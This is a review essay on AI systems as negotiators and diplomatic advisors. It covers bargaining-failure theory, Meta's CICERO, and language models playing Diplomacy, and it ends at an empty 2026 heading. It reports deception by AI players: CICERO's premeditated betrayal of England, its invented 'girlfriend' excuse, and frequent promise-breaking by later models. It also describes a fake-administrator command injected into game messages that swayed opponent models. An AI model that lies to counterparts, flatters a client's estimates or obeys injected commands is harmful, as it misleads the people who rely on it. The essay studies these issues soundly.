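# Evidence on AI systems as negotiators and diplomatic advisors

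## Why negotiations fail and what an AI advisor could change

In a negotiation, parties with partly opposed interests look for an agreement that each prefers to having none. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly large language models, can serve as agents that negotiate for one party, advisors that make recommendations to a human who decides, or mediators that work between the parties. Some foreign ministries already use such tools, in the hope that better analysis will lead to fewer needless breakdowns. Whether better analysis can prevent them depends on why talks break down, and economists and political scientists developed a fairly precise theory of that long before language models existed.

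A seller will accept 80 or more for a machine, and a buyer will pay up to 100. These figures are their reservation values, the worst deal each would accept rather than have no deal. The prices between them make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that both prefer to no deal. The difference of 20 is the surplus, the total gain from trading. If the seller needed 110, the two would be right to part without a deal. Bargaining failure occurs only when the parties reach no deal, or a poor one, although a deal better for all of them existed.

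### The bargaining range

War is the extreme case of failed negotiation. The political scientist James Fearon began *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) by observing that fighting always brings losses, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement the war ends in. A leader may expect to gain from a war, and there may be no world government to prevent it, but neither fact explains why the two sides didn't reach a deal that would have avoided those losses.

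Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory they can divide. If they fight, A takes everything with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB. War is worth p − cA to A, so A accepts any share of at least that much. It is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B concedes any share up to p + cB. The bargaining range runs from p − cA to p + cB, and its width, cA + cB, is the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. With p = 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. Slantchev (2014) points out in *Rationalist Theories of War* that even a state certain to lose keeps some leverage. With p = 1, A would still settle for 0.9, because winning costs it 0.1.

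The result holds only if the parties can divide what they are disputing and their leaders do not seek risk for its own sake. Fearon thought that real disputes usually meet the first condition, because states can add money or other issues to the bargain. When states cannot divide something, such as the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War, he attributed this mostly to domestic politics and convention.

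It also matters what each side believes. Let A put its own chance of winning at pA, and let B put A's chance at pB. A now demands at least pA − cA and B concedes at most pB + cB, so a deal exists only when pA − pB is at most cA + cB. With costs of 0.1 each:

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
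| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

When each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, no deal is acceptable to both. This can happen even when B thinks it will probably lose. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.6, the range of acceptable deals is still empty, because A's estimate exceeds B's by too much. Pessimism on both sides widens the range, and so do higher costs of war. If war cost each side 0.25, estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 for A's chance of winning would still leave deals between 0.45 and 0.55.

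An advisor could help here. If A's advisor brings its estimate down from 0.7 to 0.5 while B stays at 0.3, A's demand falls to 0.4 and a deal becomes possible, so correcting one side can be enough. But two advisors that each flatter their own client could move estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.35, eliminating the only possible deal.

### Private information and the incentive to misstate it

Fearon gave several reasons why two governments might disagree about how a war would turn out. Pride or nationalism may lead a government to overestimate its chances. The question may be so complicated that competent analysts with the same evidence reach different answers. Or each side may have private information, meaning facts about its own strength, costs or aims that the other lacks. Only private information can make fully rational governments disagree, since rational people with the same evidence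 should reach the same probabilities.

Both sides would still gain by sharing what they know. Why, then, did German leaders in 1914 not simply ask London and St Petersburg what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia? Fearon's answer is that states want good terms as well as peace, and a state that looks strong and determined gets better terms. In his model, B can announce anything before A makes its demand. If the announcement itself doesn't affect either side's payoff, B will say whatever brings the smallest demand, whether or not it is willing to fight. A therefore learns nothing useful, and the risk of war is unchanged unless A randomises its demands. The Russian warnings of July 1914 failed in this way. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some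 blustering in St. Petersburg".

A message carries information only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops meets that test, and so does a public pledge that a leader would suffer badly for breaking, but such steps also bring war closer.

A strong state sometimes has reason to look weak. Slantchev describes how the United States, before invading North Korea in 1950, searched for Chinese troop movements from the air, watched Beijing for war preparations and asked allies with Chinese contacts what to expect. Every source indicated that China would not act. But China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, marching at night, because revealing them as a deterrent would also have exposed them to American air strikes. An AI advisor with the same intelligence could easily have reached the same wrong conclusion more quickly. At most, it could have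 added a warning that if China were preparing to fight, it would have hidden the signs.

Even an accurate estimate of an opponent's strength leaves a risk of war if some doubt remains. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) use a model in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose B makes the offer to A, and they are dividing a prize worth 1. A is either strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. A knows which, but B does not, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong A will accept 0.6, and a weak A will accept 0.2. If B offers 0.6, it always gets peace and keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak, but when A is strong there is a war, which is worth 0.2 to B. The low offer is better for B on average whenever B puts the chance that A is strong below two thirds.

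Suppose B has a perfectly calibrated advisor, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the advisor reports an even chance that A is strong. B does best by making the low offer, which yields 0.5 on average, compared with 0.4 for the safe offer. But the low offer leads to war half the time. To prevent that, the advisor would have to tell a strong A from a weak one, and a weak A has good reason to make this difficult.

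Slantchev and Tarar conclude that war occurs in this model if, and only if, both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reject that as a general explanation because they find, across a wide range of models, that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The disagreement is partly about what "optimistic" means. By Slantchev and Tarar's definition, B in the example counts as optimistic although its belief is exactly right. An AI advisor that corrected inflated estimates, as most people would expect it to, would therefore not prevent wars of this kind. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, even an excellent advisor often won't be able to predict which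 crisis will end in fighting.

Information can also hurt the party that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a small game, a contest rather than a negotiation. A defender can guess which of two equally likely states of the world is the true one, or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between moves L and R. A wrong guess gives the defender −10, so without help the defender declines, the attacker's best reply is R, and the defender gets 3. If an AI that knows the true state can privately tell the defender, and the attacker knows this, guessing correctly becomes better for the defender than declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker therefore switches to L, and the defender gets only 2. The defender would gain if the AI could commit to silence, but once the AI has the answer, disclosure always looks like the helpful choice.

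The same problems occur outside war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a 1983 result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both would gain. The paper also predicts that as AI systems grow more capable, the incentive to keep secrets will limit the exchange of information more than lack of time or complex messages will. If so, faster analysis and clearer drafting would leave the larger obstacle, the incentive to keep secrets, in place.

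### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some negotiations fail even when the parties know everything about each other. In a commitment problem, both sides want a deal, but it fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

Fearon's main example is preventive war. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 every year, and both value each year's yield at nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.7 from next year on. War would reduce B's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it can expect half the stream minus 1, which is 4. If B waits, A will be stronger and will demand 0.8 a year, the most B would concede rather than fight. Even if A gave B this year's entire yield to keep the peace, B's total would be only 2.8. A permanent equal split would give each side 5, which is better than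 war for both, but B can see now that A will have no reason to honour it next year.

Both sides in this example understand the situation correctly. A better forecast may even do harm, since B would have stayed at peace if it had overlooked its coming decline. An advisor cannot make A's promise binding, but it can look for terms that depend less on trust. Fearon mentions that a rising state may give up some of the sources of its new strength, much as the European powers once expected territorial "compensation" when a rival grew. Concessions make the problem worse when what is conceded is itself a source of strength. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more.

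Advantages to attacking first can also make negotiations fail. If A wins with probability pf when it strikes first and ps when B does, a peace that neither side is tempted to break exists only when pf − ps is at most cA + cB. The inequality has the same form as the one for beliefs, but this gap comes from weapons and geography, so estimating it correctly does not remove it. An advisor could help only where leaders exaggerate the advantage, as they did in 1914.

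Private information can make a commitment problem worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's signalling models to a state that may gain a decisive advantage through AI and wants to convince a rival that it would not abuse that advantage. The rival cannot observe whether the state is restrained, and may attack early out of fear. An AI advisor could help the rival weigh the signs of restraint, but the first state would still be free to abandon that restraint later.

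### Misperception

Fearon assumed rational leaders to see what could go wrong even between them, but he suspected that real disagreements about strength often don't come from secrets about military capability. If such secrets were the main cause, a leader who met unexpected firmness should conclude that his own side was less likely to win than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. He suggested that limits on reasoning may matter more. That possibility is encouraging for AI advisors, because an advisor can help someone who has the relevant evidence but has analyzed it poorly.

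Misperception here means a mistaken belief about another party's intentions, strength or resolve. The classic study is Robert Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). According to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Jervis found that decision makers fit new information to what they already believe, see other governments as more centralised and deliberate than they are, overrate their own influence and assume that others know they mean no harm. In a later article, *War and Misperception* (1988), he judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Either error can lead to war. An aggressor may doubt that its opponents will fight, which is the danger that deterrence addresses. Two states with a dispute they could settle may also mistake each other's precautions for threats and answer with threats of their own,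 which Jervis called a spiral.

Jervis's account of Korea is worth comparing with Slantchev's. As American troops moved towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China knew the United States was no threat and so would not intervene to defend itself. India clearly understood the Chinese point of view at the time. No advisor could have learned of the hidden soldiers from the files, but one that explained how the advance looked from Beijing might have made Acheson doubt his assumption. Jervis similarly recommends hearing the opposing argument, working through the adversary's view of the world, and deciding in advance to reopen a question on less contrary evidence than would otherwise be required.

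Correct beliefs do not always prevent war, however. Jervis thought that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner. He also doubted that misread intentions were decisive in July 1914, since Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known it would face Britain as well as France and Russia. Knowing that the war would last four years might have held the governments back. In the model, a leader who underestimates the costs of war (cA or cB), as these governments did, sees a narrower bargaining range than the real one. An advisor that forecasts those costs may therefore be as useful as one that forecasts the winner.

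It will be hard to tell whether such an advisor is any good. As Jervis noted, someone who gives an event a 90% chance may have judged soundly even if it does not happen. Calibration can only be measured over many cases, and severe crises are rare.

### Agent, advisor and mediator

Evidence about one role does not carry over to another, because success means something different in each. In the first example, where any share from 0.4 to 0.6 beats war, an AI agent for A does well if it gets 0.59 instead of 0.45. The extra share comes from B, so no new surplus is created. An agent that pushes this hard will also sometimes misjudge B's limit and end with no deal, so a high average share can accompany more frequent bargaining failure.

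An AI advisor affects the outcome only through the person who reads its advice. A minister may dismiss an accurate estimate or act on a bad one, and people fit advice to their existing beliefs as much as they do intelligence reports. Testing the model alone therefore can't show whether its advice would help. Having the model play the minister doesn't fix this, because the test still leaves out how a real official would respond.

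*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, describes an AI mediator that carries useful information from one party to the other and has to propose plans that appeal to each on its own terms, since either may walk away. Both parties have the same reason to exaggerate to the mediator as to each other, unless it can check their claims or they trust it to keep a confidence. A mediator has to persuade both sides to reveal their reservation values, whereas an agent benefits from hiding its client's. A model's skill at hiding a reservation value is no evidence that it can persuade others to reveal theirs.

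## CICERO and its successors in the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy suits the study of negotiation by machines because it combines free conversation with moves that anyone can check. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, a player orders every army and fleet to hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. An attack with no more support than the defence usually ends in a standoff, so players rarely get far without help. They ask for it in private one-to-one conversations, then all seven submit their orders simultaneously. No agreement is binding. Players may write to each other about anything in full-press Diplomacy, but exchange no messages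 in the "no-press" version.

The number of supply centres is fixed, so the more one player holds, the fewer are left for the others. Two neighbours may still both do better by ending a fight and attacking someone else, which gives them a range of deals that both would prefer to fighting each other. But a high score shows only that an agent took a large share of the board, not that it prevented bargaining failures.

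### From prediction to message

Meta's program CICERO was the first to play full-press Diplomacy at a human level. Programs for chess and Go had become strong by playing against themselves, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) why self-play isn't enough for Diplomacy. It can find a strategy that no opponent beats on average when two players have strictly opposed interests, but when players need allies, it may arrive at conventions that no human ally shares. One self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even without dialogue. CICERO therefore started from human play. Its training data covered 125,261 online games, 40,408 of them with dialogue, totaling about 12.9 million messages.

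Each turn begins with a prediction. An imitation model looks at the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far, and estimates how likely a human in each player's position would be to give each possible set of orders. Meta's researchers did not rely on imitation alone, because such a model can pick up accidental links between phrases and moves. They used its output as an "anchor" for a planning algorithm called piKL, which assumes that people both pursue their own interests and behave roughly as people usually do. In piKL, player i chooses a policy πi, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, to maximise

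Ui(πi, π−i) = ui(πi, π−i) − λ · DKL(πi ‖ τi)

Here π−i is the policies of the other players, and ui is player i's expected value from the resulting position. The anchor τi is the imitation model's prediction. DKL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen policy departs from that anchor, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. piKL predicts ordinary human behaviour when λ is large and the actions with the highest expected value when λ is small.

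Suppose a player has just agreed to leave a border alone. The imitation model gives a 90% chance that the player will keep the agreement and a 10% chance of an attack, but attacking is worth 0.05 more. In each round of its calculation, piKL weights an action by its anchor probability times exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected value against the other players' current policies. At λ = 0.1 the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 15%. At λ = 0.01 it jumps to 94%. The algorithm does this for all the players, averages the result into its running prediction, and repeats, since each player's best choice depends on what the others will do. (CICERO actually drew λ from a range of values, which worked better in practice.)

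CICERO also had to keep track of who knew what. It ran piKL on its conversation with each opponent separately, so that it would not expect the victim of a joint attack to react to a plan made in private messages the victim had not seen. It then allowed for unseen coordination among the other players.

CICERO chose its own orders by looking for the best response to these predictions, with a λ of only 0.003. In the example above, the penalty for attacking would be about 0.007, far less than the gain of 0.05. So CICERO predicted that other players would act in line with their conversations but was much freer to depart from its own, which turned out to matter for the argument about its honesty.

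CICERO did not label incoming messages as true or false, but used them to predict what the sender would do. The prediction depended on how people usually act after such a message and whether the sender would gain by acting otherwise. This is a sensible way to handle messages that don't bind the sender, because the sender's incentives limit how far a message shifts the prediction. In one published example, CICERO plays France and proposes to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, withdraws its own fleet and starts to move its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

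CICERO linked its planning to its messages through what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, a set of planned orders for CICERO and for the player it was writing to. For itself, CICERO used the orders it meant to play that turn. For the recipient, it chose the orders that were best for CICERO among those the player was reasonably likely to give. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, far smaller than current chatbots, then wrote a message consistent with the intent.

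To teach the model to do this, Meta's team had to label millions of old messages with the intents behind them. The orders players eventually gave were unreliable labels because people lie or change their minds. The team instead trained a separate model to infer the intended orders, using only conversations in which an automatic lie detector found no deception about orders. Its labels matched the content of the message in 97% of a small test set, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

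In one published example, CICERO, playing England, suggests that both sides move into the English Channel so that their fleets block each other from entering. France declines because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. Given this reply, the planner chooses London to the North Sea for England and Brest to the Mid-Atlantic for France. Those orders become the intent, and the language model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

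CICERO's messages had to pass several filters before they were sent. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and together caught 83% of it in a test. Another filter removed messages that made the intended orders look less likely, and caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third recalculated what every player would do after reading the message and blocked it if CICERO would be worse off, for instance because it told a victim where the attack was coming. CICERO recalculated its intended orders whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when time ran out.

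Experts judged messages in 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with the plan when the model had intents, 83% when it had the board but no intents, and 76% when it had neither.

### Forty games against people

Meta entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and play stopped after the game year 1908. If nobody had won by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would get 61%, 24% and 15%.

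CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so CICERO's average almost entirely determines its opponents' average. CICERO earned about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

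The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but CICERO's opponents did not know that they faced an AI in that particular game. Brown and colleagues attribute this choice to earlier no-press experiments, in which some players had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. No message during the 40 games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped CICERO go unnoticed, because it occasionally contradicted its own plans or misdescribed the board, and hurried humans make similar mistakes.

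According to its developers, CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It could not choose to make a small sacrifice now so that its next promise would be more believable, or plan to reveal information, ask a question or explain itself for strategic reasons. Its planning therefore left out much of what a diplomat would regard as negotiation.

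### How much did the messages matter?

A high score in Diplomacy can come from good negotiating, good tactics or both. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two, first by having CICERO play itself. In each of 180 games, four copies of CICERO stayed silent and three could send messages. Those three wrote normally in a third of the games, were limited to content about game actions in another third, and sent messages taken at random from old games in the rest.

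The type of message hardly mattered. The best condition, in which only game actions got through, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France added 2.8 compared with playing Russia, the middling power. This is fairly strong evidence that CICERO did not need conversation to beat other copies of itself. It is weaker evidence about games with people, since seven copies of the same program may be able to anticipate each other without talking.

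Wongkamjan and colleagues then organised 24 games with human players recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four humans, and CICERO played all the remaining powers. Turns lasted ten minutes, and this time the players knew that at least one opponent was a computer. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games.

That figure partly reflects how many seats CICERO had. It filled 99 of the 168, so it would have won about 14 games even if it had only been as good as the humans. The averages for each power are better evidence of its strength. CICERO finished with more supply centres than humans did as all seven powers, though the gap varied widely. It averaged 7.9 centres against 1.0 for humans as Austria and 6.9 against 1.1 as Turkey, but only 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

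The study also measured persuasion directly. Before any negotiation began, human players entered the orders they planned to give. For CICERO, the researchers read its intents. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. A commitment counted as broken if a player announced or agreed to a move and then did not make it.

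| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Humans were about twice as successful as CICERO at persuading other humans, though both tried in around 8% of messages. This may be partly because recipients knew a machine was playing, since they could identify it fairly reliably by the end of a game. Their average F-score, which penalizes both missed machines and false accusations, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81. The study can't show how much of the gap came from weaker arguments and how much from greater distrust, but the combined effect is what matters to anyone who wants to use an AI agent openly.

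Players distrusted CICERO more than they distrusted each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. They were also very bad at identifying lies. Of the 162 human messages that other humans took for lies, the senders had marked only five as lies.

People were also more willing to lie to CICERO than to other humans. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but both percentages are shares of all messages that humans sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are roughly 5.3% and 2.0%, which reduces the gap from a factor of about six to less than three.

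The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. An automatic parser turned each message into the moves it proposed, and software compared these with the final orders. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they agreed with only 20 of the 39 that the detector had flagged, a precision of 0.51, and found another eight that it had missed. The parser sometimes invented a move when a player had simply replied "Sure". In another case, Italy agreed to retreat if its unit was driven out of Serbia, and the parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia. The persuasion detector had a higher precision of 0.81.

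About half of the detector's flags were wrong, so the true gap between the two rates, 0.76% and 1.5%, could be smaller or larger if the detector handles human writing differently from CICERO's. The rates are also per message rather than per promise, so a player who sends many messages but makes few promises will look reliable. CICERO sent about twice as many messages per seat as humans did. The data suggest that CICERO broke promises about specific moves no more often than people did, but they can't establish that it was half as likely to do so.

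Players can also persuade through their moves. Meta's no-press program Diplodocus, also from 2022, often played Germany as a naval power in the early game, although people traditionally rely on German armies. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra admires the opening but won't play it in full, because it goes "all in" on a single alliance. The opening therefore gives the ally evidence of good faith, since a player planning a betrayal would hesitate to use it.

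### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that their agent, CICERO, had reached human-level play and was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the team, went further on Twitter, saying that by design it would "never intentionally backstab" because every message matched its current plans. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published game transcripts and concluded the opposite in *AI Deception*, calling CICERO "an expert liar".

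Park and colleagues' most serious case comes from a game in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone did so. Once England seemed convinced, CICERO told Germany that they could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. In the same game, CICERO agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack it. In another game, CICERO played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

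After CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This is the best-known example of its deception, though it was unrelated to strategy. The journal version of *AI deception* (2024) still lists CICERO among the systems that have learned to deceive.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each side means by deception. Lewis's test is whether a message matches the sender's plan at the moment of sending. Wongkamjan and colleagues compare announced moves with final orders, while acknowledging that deception is broader than that. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth, and they don't require any intention to deceive. The same message can pass one test and fail another:

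| Message | Lewis: matches the current plan? | Wongkamjan and colleagues: broken commitment? | Park and colleagues: deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promised move that the sender meant, then dropped without notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, if part of a pattern that helps the sender |
| A friendly offer of alliance, followed by an attack | Mentions no orders to compare | No | Yes, if part of such a pattern |
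| A promise to defend England, made after planning the invasion | Depends on that turn's orders | Only if it names a specific move | Yes |
| The girlfriend excuse | Mentions no orders to compare | No | Yes |

CICERO's design explains much of the pattern. An intent is a list of orders, and no order corresponds to a conditional promise, such as one to defend England if somebody invades. The language model could therefore write such a promise in the style of its human training data when nothing in the plan committed CICERO to keeping it. Small talk about absences had no connection to the planner. Even for ordinary moves, the filter missed about a third of the messages that contradicted the plan.

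CICERO may also have failed Lewis's test, because the sequence of messages makes it plausible that what it told England contradicted its plans for that same turn. However, Park and colleagues chose striking cases and did not estimate how common they were. A low overall rate of broken commitments can still include a few decisive betrayals. Counting all broken promises equally hides this, because one well-timed attack on an ally can decide the game.

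The narrow kind of honesty that Meta built into CICERO is less useful to a negotiating partner than it sounds. CICERO's statements about its current orders were mostly accurate, but it recalculated its plan after every message and dropped an agreement when a better option appeared. This is the commitment problem again, since England may believe everything France says today and still have no reason to rely on it next year. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) instead gives no-press agents a protocol for agreeing on joint plans as binding contracts. That solves the problem within the game, but real states have nobody to enforce such a contract.

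### General language models in full-press Diplomacy

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play full-press Diplomacy without the specialised planner or large archive of human games that CICERO required. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a test harness, software that describes the board in text and passes messages and orders between the models and the game. For each unit, the model receives a list of legal moves, neighbouring regions, nearby enemies and the closest supply centres to capture. It also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If a model fails to produce valid orders after a retry, its units hold.

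In the benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and a small model, Devstral-Small, plays the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and games ended no later than the game year 1925. The score is the number of years survived plus the supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. For example, a model that reaches 1925 with 16 centres but no win would get 41 points.

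| Model | Score (20 games as France) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the leading ones were too close to rank. All of these models are now well behind the frontier. The set-up inflated their results, since France is the easiest power to play and the opponents were weak. These results can't be compared with CICERO's, which came from games against people.

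Scores in this benchmark also depend heavily on the prompt. By default, the smaller models ordered most of their units to hold. For Mistral-Small, that share fell from 59% to 24% with a prompt that firmly instructed it to attack. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three.

OpenAI's o3 held a large army in most games yet stayed on unusually good terms with its neighbours. To see whether those good relations held it back, Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021), while the gap with messages was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). They suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. That is possible, but finding a statistically significant gap in only one condition does not prove that the two gaps differ, and each condition had only 20 games.

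Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, a set of planning and social reasoning tests, found a similar and larger effect in games with four language-model players:

| Model | Supply centres without negotiation | Supply centres with negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 |

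The two strongest planners did worse once they had to negotiate, while the weaker models did as well as before or better. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the strain of conversation disrupting a model's chain of reasoning. Their own figures partly contradict this explanation, because disrupted reasoning should lead to more failed moves, and o1 made fewer when it negotiated. The share of its moves that succeeded rose from 70% to 85%, and the share of its attacks that succeeded rose from 44% to 83%.

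The messages o1 sent fit the explanation that Duffy and colleagues propose for o3. Other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals, the highest rate of any model, and it sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one. DeepSeek-R1 sent about as many hostile messages as peaceful ones, and its results did not change. So o1 may have been quite successful at reaching agreements and lost territory as a result. However, the published totals have no margins of error, and another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the messages.

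If restraint is the right explanation, then Diplomacy penalises a trait that might be useful elsewhere. An agent loses points in the game when it honours a truce it could gain by breaking, but the same restraint would sometimes prevent a war in a dispute where fighting destroys value.

#### Promises and pressure between models

Some later models often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues studied eight games for each of four models, using GPT-4o to find promises in the models' messages and judge whether their next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. These rates are far higher than CICERO's 0.76%, but that figure is a share of messages, most of which contained no promise.

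Whether a promise was broken depended more on the type of promise than on the model. The four models broke 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60–78% of promises to join an attack and 66–76% of promises to support another unit. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that models act strategically, keeping the promises that require little sacrifice. However, support orders are the hardest to write correctly, small models often get them wrong, and the judge counted a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise. Some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes, which have the same result for the ally but need a different remedy.

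Two games with Kimi-K2 show how much behaviour can depend on the opponent. As France against the weak Devstral-Small, it sent Italy an ultimatum, got what it demanded, and later invaded anyway. As Turkey against o3, it gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. With that gain, o3 pressed on towards Ankara and eliminated Turkey within two years. In its last message, Turkey accepted o3's terms and passed on intelligence about Italy. Finland refused to give Stalin the islands in 1939 because it feared exactly this sequence of events. Two games are only anecdotes, but they suggest that agents meant for real use should be tested for whether they concede more to a stronger opponent than the position requires.

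In a separate experiment, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one round of messages to improve relations, using a method the researchers chose. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved little. Lies and sincere apologies did better, with lies succeeding in 11% of cases. A fake administrator's command, inserted into the message, succeeded in 31% and improved the relationship more than twice as much. Mistral-Small played all the targets, so the ranking may not carry over to other models. The fake command works because a language model, unlike a human negotiator, receives its opponent's messages and its owner's instructions as the same kind of text, so it isn't persuasion in the ordinary sense.

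#### Human and machine tactics

In December 2025, Li, Ng and colleagues studied negotiating style rather than results in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They sorted messages into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. A language model labelled the messages in a large archive of games between humans, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 128 messages.

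All eight tactics were positively correlated with gaining supply centres in the same game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak. The strongest accounts for about 6% of the variation, and prediction models using the tactics were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is also unclear whether the tactics led to success or success led to the tactics, since a player who is doing well has more allies to write to and more moves to discuss. Winners used more of these tactics even at an equal number of supply centres, but that comparison cannot rule out other advantages.

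Li and colleagues then gave three small models 1,000 situations from human games and asked each to write the next reply. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 differed most from humans, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from humans who were gaining ground brought the models closer to human style.

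None of the models played a game, so nobody knows whether the more human style would have helped them win. CICERO's record is a reason to be cautious about assuming it would. CICERO wrote well enough to pass as a person for 40 games, but people who knew a machine was playing followed its suggestions only half as often as they followed each other's.

### Results from 2026

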